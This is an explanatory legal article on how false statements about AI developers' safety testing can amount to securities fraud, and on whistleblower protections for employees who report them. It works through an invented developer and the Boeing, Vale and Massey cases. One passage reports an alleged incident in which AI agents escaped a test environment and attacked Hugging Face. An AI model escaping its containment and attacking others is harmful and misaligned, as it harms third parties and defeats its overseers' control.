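# Securities Law and Protected Disclosure of Misstated AI Safety Practices

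## How a broken safety promise becomes a securities matter

US securities law forbids companies, including AI developers, from deceiving people who buy or sell their shares. AI developers make many safety statements, which are claims about how they test, secure, limit and oversee their systems. A developer that gives investors a false safety statement may have committed securities fraud. An employee who knows of it can report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law, and may gain legal protection against retaliation and sometimes a cash award.

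Securities law is an odd way to enforce AI safety promises. Congress passed the main securities statutes in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, to protect people's savings, and nothing in them limits how dangerous a product may be. Insiders turn to securities law because the SEC can demand documents and people who report have established protections.

### Issuers, investors and the SEC

A security is a share, note, option or similar investment interest. It does not have to trade on an exchange, so the stock options a start-up gives an engineer as part of their pay are usually securities. The issuer is the company that originally sells or grants the security.

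An issuer that wants to sell shares to the general public must register the sale with the SEC and publish a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for its public offering on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company makes a safety statement to investors by presenting its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The same page carries a standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read such filings and send back questions, but they do not watch developers test their models. If the description of the testing is false, the people who run the tests are best placed to know.

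In a private placement, the issuer sells to selected investors, usually funds, other companies and wealthy individuals, without registering the sale. It normally sends the SEC only a short notice, called Form D. Anthropic used both a public offering and a private placement in the same week. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had raised about $81 billion from its public offering at $83 a share and was raising another $26 billion at the same price through a private placement, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. The same prohibition of fraud applies to both sales, although their paperwork differs a great deal.

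That last point matters for anyone who works at a company without listed shares, and the SEC has acted on it. According to Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges*, a law firm's survey, the founder of the shopping app Nate raised over $42 million from private investors. The SEC and the Department of Justice charged him with securities fraud, alleging that he misrepresented what the app's AI could do.

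A reporting company is one that must file regular public reports with the SEC, usually because its shares are listed on an exchange. An unlisted company can also become one, for example by selling registered bonds to the public. A private lab is an AI developer that is neither a reporting company nor a consolidated subsidiary of one (a subsidiary whose accounts the parent includes in its own). Whether a developer is a private lab has little bearing on whether lying to its investors is fraud, but it greatly affects how the law treats an employee who reports the lie.

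### Why an employee would use investor-protection law

Most safety commitments by AI developers are voluntary. If a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities or to hold back a release until it has certain safeguards, and then doesn't, it may not have broken any law. One exception is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But many promises fall outside such rules, and an employee who sees a company break one may find that no regulator is responsible for acting on it.

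Securities law can apply even when no law requires a safety practice, because it governs what a company tells investors about that practice. Suppose a lab tells investors that an outside team tests every model before release, then releases two models without the test. Skipping the test may not itself be illegal. But if the lab then raises money while telling new investors that every model goes through the test, it has made a false statement in the sale of securities. Whether that amounts to fraud depends on further conditions, chiefly that the fact was important to investors and that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, the truth.

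A promise about the future is harder to use in a securities case than a claim about the present. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe. If Anthropic later rushed out a model, that would not show that Amodei's words were false when he spoke them. A broken promise becomes a securities matter mainly when the company never meant to keep it, or when it kept telling investors that it was honouring the promise after it had stopped.

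The exact wording of a safety promise matters a lot, as does the document it appears in. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the company's October filing that Anthropic does not intend to pace the frontier on its own and, apart from admitting outside evaluators, wants the rest to happen across the whole industry. Amodei's pledge three weeks later probably doesn't contradict this, though it appears to, since a company can hold back its own model until the tests are done without agreeing to slow down for its rivals' sake. An insider who wanted to show that investors had been misled would have to say which of the two statements was untrue, and in what respect.

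Honest disclosure of danger, however, is lawful. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose. Commenting on that interview, Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) points out that companies may take enormous financial risks so long as they do not mislead investors about them. Anthropic's IPO filing is a good example of a company disclosing serious risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages deals with risks. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim that the danger had not been disclosed.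 The investor would have a stronger claim if the company had described something as a mere possibility when it had already happened.

A safety concern alone is not a securities violation, however serious it is, but guidance for employees sometimes fails to separate the two. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists among possible violations both a discrepancy between public statements and internal reality and "underlying safety concerns" that might interest any federal agency. Of these, the discrepancy is central to a securities case. Outside criticism alone does not establish a violation either. Constantin notes that on the eve of Anthropic's first trading day, a group of scientists signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". That is an opinion, and it identifies no fact that Anthropic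 misreported to its shareholders.

Other laws can also reach false safety statements. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing under its own unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and it claims that OpenAI misled the public and its users. A securities case over the same events would also have to show that OpenAI gave this assurance, or one like it, to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

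It is unclear how willing the SEC is to bring such a case. Gesmer Updegrove expects the next wave of AI enforcement to concern financing arrangements and the durability of revenue, and its forecast does not include safety testing. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a note for companies by the law firm Debevoise, observes that enforcement has moderated under the current administration but warns that the time limit for bringing securities fraud claims will outlast that administration. A report that produces no enforcement action in 2026 could therefore still matter to a later SEC.

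Some researchers want disclosure law designed to expose false safety claims, so that exposure doesn't depend on an employee happening to notice them. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that markets need disclosures to function well and that these are still lacking in AI. They look for lessons in how the SEC treats cybersecurity incidents.

### Three separate questions

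People who discuss AI whistleblowing often treat it as one question, whether the employee was right to speak up. The law asks three, and the answers can come apart:

- Did the company break the law?
- May the employee speak, given what he or she has signed?
- Is the employee protected from punishment afterwards?

Whether the company broke the law depends on what it told investors, whether that was true, and what its managers knew. The employee's own position does not affect the answer.

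Whether the employee may speak depends on the agreements they signed and whom they tell. A confidentiality agreement may validly stop an engineer from giving a journalist the details of a model, but it cannot stop her from telling the SEC about a possible fraud. That limit comes from SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

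A company can break this rule even if all its safety statements are true. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that in July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, their lawyer (Kohn, 2024) urged the agency to make sure that such agreements were not interfering with the right to report. He argued that if insiders cannot speak safely to the authorities, the government loses its best source of information about the technology.

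Under the two main federal provisions, protection from retaliation depends mostly on the kind of employer and on who received the report. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of reporting companies who report suspected fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act, added by the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, creates the SEC's whistleblower awards and protects people who report to the SEC, whether or not their employer is listed.

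So an employee of a private lab who tells only her manager that the company lied to its investors may lose her job and be covered by neither provision, even if she is right. An employee of a listed company, however, can be protected if he reasonably but mistakenly believes that he has seen a fraud.

A recent lawsuit illustrates the difference between a retaliation claim and a securities claim. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says he had complained repeatedly that the company's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law. xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. Kim sued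 in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. The newspaper's account mentions no false statement to investors and no report to the SEC. Without at least a suspicion of fraud, federal securities law would have offered him little help, even at a listed company.

### Which AI developers are listed

In early June 2026, staff at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the best-known American developers, worked for companies without listed shares. Six months later, this was still true only of OpenAI's staff.

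SpaceX went public first. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June and ranked among the world's largest publicly traded companies, alongside Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet (Avcioglu, 2026, *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T*). xAI, by then a SpaceX subsidiary, did not list its own shares. xAI's name has since changed. The nonprofit groups that sued five developers in November called it SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

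OpenAI has moved more slowly. By June 2026 it had filed confidentially for a public offering, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may delay public debut until 2027, targets $1 trillion valuation* (2026). A confidential filing starts the SEC's review but does not make the company a reporting company. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported an expected listing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Because it was still selling securities, the ban on fraud applied to whatever it told those investors.

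The table shows the position as of 1 December 2026, except for the two smaller labs, whose status dates are in the last column.

| Employer | Status | Since when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (parent: Alphabet) | Listed | August 2004 |
| Meta | Listed | May 2012, as Facebook |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed | 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed | First traded 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private | Listing expected in the first half of 2027 |
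| Safe Superintelligence | Private | Founded 2024; status as of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | Founded 2025; status as of 2025 |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Smaller labs like these can stop being classed as private without a public offering of their own if a listed company buys them and consolidates their accounts.

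A retaliation claim generally depends on the employer's status at the time of the events. Kim lost his job about nine months before SpaceX listed, but an xAI engineer who raised the same concerns in July 2026 would have done so inside a listed group.

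## Testing whether a safety statement can be fraud

Two provisions cover most cases in which the SEC accuses a company of lying to investors. The SEC made the first, Rule 10b-5, under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948). It forbids schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and business practices that operate as a fraud, whenever these occur "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". The second, Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, has similar wording in the U.S. Code but applies only to people who offer or sell securities.

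To win a case about a false safety statement, the SEC generally has to prove four elements:

- The company made a false or misleading statement.
- The misstated fact was material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.
- The people responsible had a blameworthy state of mind. For some charges this means scienter, which is intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. For others carelessness is enough.
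- The statement had the required link to a purchase, sale or offer of securities.

### An invented example: Larkfield

Larkfield, an invented private AI developer, raises $2 billion in June by selling new shares to investment funds at a price that values the company at $20 billion. One slide in its presentation to the funds reads, "No model enters internal use before passing our dangerous-capability tests." The tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Internal use means that Larkfield's staff work with the model, perhaps to write code, before any customer can.

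An engineer at Larkfield knows that the slide is false. The company put five models into internal use over the previous year, and staff began using two of them before they had passed the tests. The engineer maintains the access logs, which show the dates. She also knows that management was told, because the head of testing copied her on a May email to the chief executive and the finance chief that named the two models. Nobody corrected the slide. As far as anyone knows, the two models have done no harm.

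### A false or misleading statement

The slide describes a present practice, allows no exceptions, and can be checked against the company's own logs. Courts treat such claims as statements of fact. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. The Court called this a "determinate, verifiable statement", which would be untrue if a competitor had released a higher-resolution set a month earlier, even if she did not know about it.

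Larkfield's lawyers would probably start with the wording. They might argue that "internal use" means release to the whole staff, and that only a small research team had the two models early. Or they might say that "our dangerous-capability tests" refers to a short screening that both models did pass. The engineer's position is much better if a company document defines these terms the way she understands them. Other text in the presentation matters too, because investors read a sentence together with the hedges and disclaimers around it. A footnote saying that management may approve exceptions could keep the slide from being misleading.

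A true statement can also mislead if it leaves out something the listener needs in order to understand it. The leading case on these half-truths is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored, among other liquids, a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. A United Nations body had adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel from 2020, which Macquarie did not discuss in its offering documents. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor sued Macquarie for not disclosing the limit.

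The Court ruled unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements. An investor must identify something the company said and show that the missing fact made it misleading. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

If Larkfield's presentation had never mentioned testing, the engineer's knowledge would therefore not support a claim under that part of the rule, however alarming the two lapses were. If a slide had said "We run dangerous-capability tests on our models", that would have been literally true of at least three of the five models. It could still have been a half-truth, depending on whether a reasonable investor would take it to mean that Larkfield tested every model before use.

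In *Macquarie*, the Court expressly did not decide whether the other parts of Rule 10b-5, on schemes and fraudulent practices, can cover pure silence. It also pointed out that the SEC can enforce its own disclosure requirements directly. Reporting companies, for instance, must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the registration statement a company files for a public offering omits required facts, but Larkfield has not filed one.

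### Opinions

A company can soften a claim by putting "we believe" in front of it. This gives some legal protection, but less than companies sometimes hope. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The case arose under Section 11, and lower courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

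Suppose Larkfield had told the funds, "We believe our models are safe for internal use." The simplest way to challenge that statement is to show that the speaker didn't believe it. An internal message in which the chief executive calls one of the models too dangerous to leave running overnight would be strong evidence. A statement of belief might also contain a claim of fact. "We believe our models are safe because an outside laboratory tests each one" is false if the laboratory tests only some of them, even if the speaker sincerely believes the models are safe.

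A sincere opinion can still mislead if it lacks the basis that investors would expect. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. By the same reasoning, an investor who hears that a developer believes its models are safe probably assumes that someone has evaluated them. A more specific opinion implies more investigation. The Court said that a chief executive who believes she has 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably checked more closely than one who believes she has enough to meet demand. Similarly, a developer that believes its filters block 99% of dangerous requests has presumably measured the rate.

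But internal disagreement alone does not make a statement of belief misleading. The Court imagined a company whose six senior lawyers approved a practice while one junior lawyer had doubts. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning those doubts, even if they later prove correct. Safety staff are often in the junior lawyer's position. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous, and whose more experienced colleagues considered her evidence and disagreed, would have a hard time showing that the company's stated confidence misled anyone. She would have a better case if no one had evaluated the model, or if the people who did had reached the opposite conclusion from the one management gave investors.

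### Promises and forecasts

As with Amodei's pledge to pace training, a broken promise such as "We will test every model we build next year" supports a fraud claim mainly if the company never meant to keep it. Evidence of that might be that management had already decided to skip the tests, or that the testing budget was too small to run them. A promise can also imply a statement about the present. "We will continue to test every model before internal use" implies that the company does so now, which would be false at Larkfield.

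Listed companies have extra protection for forecasts. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields a company from private lawsuits if it attached meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or non-reporting companies, so Larkfield could not use it. It also does not apply when the SEC sues.

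### Risks described as hypothetical

Companies usually give investors a list of risk factors, which are things that might go wrong. A warning on that list can mislead if the event has already happened.

Suppose that Larkfield's presentation also said in small print, "Staff might begin using a model before we have finished testing it." This line seems to take back the absolute claim on the slide, but staff had already used models before testing was finished twice. An investor who reads that something might happen will probably assume that it hasn't, and in that case the warning is itself a half-truth. An honest version would have said that it had happened with two of the last five models.

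Courts do not all accept this argument. On one view, readers understand that risk factors are about the future and would not take them as a report on the past. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states has been more receptive. In 2023 it let investors proceed with a suit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, the company knew this had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it, so the disagreement remains.

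The argument works best when the warning closely matches the past event. Suppose a company warns that a security breach could harm its reputation, when a breach has already occurred that nobody outside has noticed. The company can argue that the harm it warned about has not happened yet. Investors can reply that they needed to know about the breach itself. An insider should therefore compare the exact event in the warning with the one in the company's records.

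### Materiality

A false statement about something trivial is not securities fraud. The modern test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 case about shareholder votes. A fact that a company left out is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this test for Rule 10b-5 in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the investor's decision. But the Court did not want to set the bar too low, because companies would then bury shareholders in trivia to protect themselves.

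Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, usually fails this test. No sensible investor pays more for a share because the company says it takes safety seriously. Almost any developer could say the same, and no record could prove it wrong. Courts usually treat codes of conduct in a similar way, since a code describes how staff should behave rather than how they have behaved. AI developers' published safety frameworks are a harder case because many combine broad aspirations with specific procedures. A company that tells investors it follows its framework is making a claim that its records can contradict.

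*Basic* concerned an uncertain event, a possible merger. Basic Incorporated began meeting a prospective buyer, Combustion Engineering, in September 1976. It then publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold earlier sued. Basic argued that merger talks cannot be material until the two sides agree on a price and structure, because so many talks collapse.

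The Court rejected this. It said that when an event may or may not happen, materiality depends on weighing the event's probability against its magnitude for the company. A merger in which a small company disappears is the most important thing that can happen to it, so even early talks may be material. The Court also rejected the idea that denying a fact automatically makes it material, so Larkfield's lapses are not material merely because the slide denies them.

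An AI catastrophe fits this way of thinking fairly well because it has a low probability and an enormous magnitude. For Larkfield's slide, the relevant risk is the amount the skipped tests added, not the total risk of building AI. Suppose they added a 1% chance of an accident that would make Larkfield's shares worthless. On a $20 billion company, that is an expected loss of $200 million, and the new investors, who own a tenth, would bear $20 million of it. Most funds would want to know about that. If the added chance was one in ten thousand, the new investors' share of the expected loss would be only $200,000 on an investment of $2 billion, which is not enough by itself to show that they would want to know.

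Courts do not use such a formula, and *Basic* quotes an advisory committee's view that materiality cannot be reduced to one. But the calculation shows a drawback of using securities law for this purpose, which is that magnitude means the size of the effect on the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. An accident that kills a million people costs them no more through their Larkfield shares than one that only bankrupts the company, so the law gives little or no extra weight to most of the harm that safety staff worry about.

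The best argument for materiality at Larkfield may therefore begin with the risk that large customers will leave a supplier that skips its own tests, or that regulators will investigate it. Both are far more likely than a catastrophe. The lapses are also evidence that management either can't or won't enforce its own rules, which affects how far investors can trust everything else it told them. And Larkfield chose to make the claim in a presentation meant to sell shares.

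Larkfield would reply that the funds were buying revenue growth and that a few weeks' delay in testing two internal models did not affect that growth. If both models passed when the company finally tested them, Larkfield would cite that too. Passing would be some evidence that the risk was small, but it wouldn't settle materiality, because the question is what an investor would have wanted to know in June. The engineer could help the SEC respond by finding out how seriously the leadership took the skipped tests. Under *Basic*, courts in merger cases look for signs of interest at the highest levels of the company, such as board resolutions. Board minutes about the skipped tests, or written questions about testing from one of the funds, would be similar evidence here. Of the four elements, materiality is probably the one on which Larkfield has the best chance of winning.

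### Six sentences compared

The table ranks six sentences, from weakest to strongest, by how well each would support a claim if it had appeared in Larkfield's presentation in place of the slide and the other facts were the same.

| Sentence | Support for a claim | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We take safety seriously." | Almost none | Too vague for any record to contradict, and no investor would rely on it |
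| "Our people should put safety before speed." | Very weak | A standard for staff, which two lapses do not make false |
| "We will test every model we build next year." | Weak | False in June only if management did not intend to do it |
| "We believe our testing is thorough." | Moderate | An opinion, but the May email suggests that management lacked a basis for it |
| "Staff might use a model before we finish testing it." | Fairly strong | It had already happened twice, though some courts would read the warning as being only about the future |
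| "Every model is tested before internal use." | Strong | A present fact with no exceptions, which the logs can disprove |

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a statement can be fraud. "We aim to test every model before internal use" is close to an aspiration, and two failures in five attempts might not make it false. The last sentence in the table, "Every model is tested before internal use," is slightly weaker than Larkfield's real slide because it doesn't mention passing. If a model failed the tests and went into use anyway, Larkfield's slide would be false, but the sentence in the table would still be literally true, and the SEC would have to argue that it was a half-truth.

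### State of mind

Every charge depends partly on what the company's leaders knew, but some charges require more than others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). Aaron supervised salesmen at a brokerage firm, and two of them were telling customers that a lawn-care company, Lawn-A-Mat, was about to manufacture a small car. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer telephoned Aaron twice to say the statements were false. Aaron promised that they would stop, passed the complaint on to one of the salesmen, and did nothing else.

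An appeals court held that the SEC needed to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Supreme Court disagreed in part, based on the wording of each provision. Section 10(b) prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", which implies intent to deceive, so a violation of Rule 10b-5 requires that intent, known as scienter. So does a violation of the first paragraph of Section 17(a), which covers schemes to defraud. The Court found nothing in the second paragraph to suggest such a requirement, and it read the third as concerning the effect on buyers rather than the seller's guilt.

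| Provision | What it forbids | What the SEC must prove about state of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with a purchase or sale | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in an offer or sale | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a material misstatement or half-truth | Negligence |
| Section 17(a)(3) | Practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser | Negligence |

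*Aaron* did not decide whether recklessness can count as scienter. Most lower courts now say it can, if the speaker ignored an obvious danger of misleading people.

Larkfield's position looks similar to Aaron's, because in both cases someone who knew the facts told the people in charge and the false statements continued. The May email is therefore the engineer's most valuable evidence. If the chief executive read it and then showed the slide to the funds in June, the SEC has a good argument for scienter. He might answer that he never opened the email, or that he thought the slide described the policy rather than its results. If a court believed him, the charges that require scienter would probably fail unless he had been reckless. The SEC could still argue under Section 17(a)(2) that a careful company would have checked such an absolute claim before raising $2 billion on it.

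If the head of testing had never sent the email, and only he and the engineer had known about the early use, the slide would be just as false. But scienter would be very hard to prove, because the people who made the statement believed it, and the case would depend on whether they were negligent. An insider who knows that a claim is untrue should therefore also ask who else knew, and when. A warning sent to management after the sale is much weaker evidence of what management knew when it made the claim.

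### The link to a purchase or sale

Larkfield showed the slide to the funds to sell them shares, so this element is easily met. Section 17(a) covers offers as well as sales. If one fund saw the slide and declined to invest, the SEC could still cite the offer to that fund under the first and third paragraphs. The second paragraph requires the seller to have obtained money or property by means of the statement, and the other funds' $2 billion meets that requirement. Rule 10b-5 covers fraud by buyers as well as sellers, so it could apply if a company misled its shareholders while buying back their shares.

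The link to a sale is less clear when the false statement appears elsewhere, such as in a blog post for customers. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier appeals court ruling that Rule 10b-5 applies to false assertions made "in a manner reasonably calculated to influence the investing public". A listed company's blog post about its safety testing could meet that description, since anyone can read it and then buy shares. A post by Larkfield, whose shares the public cannot buy, would be harder to connect with a sale unless the company sent it to the funds or repeated it in their documents. Timing also matters. If Larkfield had first shown the slide in August, after the funds had paid, it could not have influenced their purchase, although it might have affected a later one. Which investors saw which document is a separate question, and private rounds and listings have their own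 rules about it.

### What the SEC does not have to prove

Investors who sue for their own losses have to prove more than the SEC does. They must show reliance, meaning that the false statement played a part in their decision to buy or sell, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014). They must also prove that the fraud caused them a financial loss, and paying too much is not enough by itself. The Open Casebook, a free collection of legal teaching materials, traces this rule to the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in a case against Dura Pharmaceuticals. The buyer normally has to wait until the truth comes out and the price falls. In 1995, Congress also made private securities suits harder to start by requiring investors to set out their allegations in much more detail.

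The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. Those requirements connect a particular investor's injury to the defendant's lie, and the SEC sues to enforce the law rather than to recover its own losses. Charges that require only negligence are also available mainly to the SEC. In *Aaron*, the Supreme Court noted that it had never decided whether investors may sue under Section 17(a), and most lower courts have since said that they may not.

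Investors can prove reliance more easily against a listed company than against a private one. *Basic* lets courts presume that people who trade on an open and developed market rely on the market price, and that the price reflects any important public falsehood. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the market already knew the truth. Larkfield's shares have no such market, so each fund would have to show that the slide influenced its own decision. That would be very difficult for a fund whose managers never opened the presentation.

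The funds would also have trouble showing a loss. If Larkfield raises more money in December at a higher price, their shares will have gained value on paper, and they will have no loss to claim. The SEC could bring its case without showing that investors lost money, even if the two models never cause any harm.

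## What the SEC and courts have done about false safety claims

Larkfield is an invented company, and no court appears to have decided a federal securities case about how an AI developer tests its models. The closest cases concern aircraft, dams, coal mines and software security. In each, a company assured people that something was safe, and the SEC or shareholders alleged that it knew or should have known otherwise. Boeing and the mining company Vale settled, so their cases are better evidence of what the SEC is willing to charge than of what a judge would accept. Judges ruled in the cases against Massey Energy, a coal producer, and SolarWinds, a software company, but only on whether the claims could go forward.

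### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. Boeing then issued a press release assuring the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already found that a flight-control function called MCAS was a continuing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. The press release mentioned neither fact, but it included selected findings from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, edited and approved the release.

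A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. About six weeks later, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that no surprise or gap had slipped through the plane's certification. The SEC found that he knew of information calling parts of the certification into question.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC said that both had known about the safety problem, yet it charged them only with negligence. NYU's *Defendant Name*, a database entry on Boeing, quotes the phrase "failure to exercise reasonable care" from the SEC's order. Companies can probably accept an accusation of carelessness more easily than one of lying, and this helps to explain such settlements. The case also suggests that the SEC could seek a large penalty from Larkfield even if the chief executive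 convinced everyone that he never opened the May email.

Boeing's phrase "as safe as any airplane" would look like puffery or opinion on its own. It became misleading because Boeing reported the reassuring findings and withheld an unfavourable one of its own. An AI developer would run a similar risk if, after an accident, it published only the favourable findings from an outside evaluator's report while its engineers were already fixing a fault described in the part it left out.

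### Vale's dam certificates

Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, had shares listed in New York. In January 2019 its Brumadinho dam in Brazil, which held potentially toxic mining waste, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in judging dam safety and that inspectors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates, and known for years that the dam did not meet international standards. The SEC said Vale raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets while concealing this.

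The Vale case is probably the closest match to a dispute over AI testing, because the alleged deception concerned the safety checks themselves. The claim that every dam had a certificate may have been literally true, but according to the SEC it misled investors because of how Vale got the certificates. Similarly, an AI developer could have a certificate for every model and tell investors that an outside laboratory had passed them all, even though it had sent the laboratory more cautious versions than the ones its customers use.

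Vale made many of these claims in sustainability reports, which companies write for a wide readership that includes investors. The SEC treated false statements in those reports like any others. It could treat an AI developer's safety framework or transparency report the same way if investors rely on it when deciding whether to buy shares.

Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, which the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) divides into a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (the return of improper gains) with interest. Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reported that Vale admitted nothing and that the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud. The court entered final judgment on 11 April 2023, according to NYU. The complaint about manipulated audits and a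 collapsed dam therefore ended without a finding of intent. The payment was less than 1.5% of the more than $4 billion in market value that Vale lost after the collapse.

### Massey Energy's injury rate

The largest sum in any of these cases came from a shareholder suit against Massey Energy, which ran 56 coal mines in the eastern United States. After two of its miners died in a fire in 2006, Massey told investors that it had made safety its first priority. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Massey's shares fell 11.4% the next day, and investors led by a Massachusetts state pension fund sued under Rule 10b-5.

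The US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss investors' suit over Massey's allegedly false safety claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012). At that stage a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Massey committed fraud. But the court explained in detail why false safety claims can matter to investors.

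Massey had repeatedly reported one safety figure in SEC filings, press releases and talks to analysts. It was the number of non-fatal injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. It counted only injuries that made a miner miss at least one working day or put him on restricted duties. Almost six months after the explosion, Massey admitted that the figures it had reported were too low.

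| Year | Rate Massey first reported | Corrected rate | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28% |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 30% |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40% |

Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures, but miners gave Congress a different explanation. One testified that the company paid injured men to sit in the bathhouse or stay at home so they would not fill out accident paperwork. The investors also alleged that two senior executives' pay depended partly on the injury rate, which would have given them a reason to keep it low.

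The court readily accepted that the rate was material to investors, because Massey had promoted it as evidence of its progress since the 2006 deaths. The court also said that a company boasting of this figure had to give a balanced view of its safety record. The investors alleged that Massey had left out its record of serious safety violations, which was worse than the national average, and its system for warning miners that government inspectors had arrived. An AI developer could face a similar argument about half-truths if it publishes a falling rate of harmful answers but leaves out more serious failures that the rate doesn't count.

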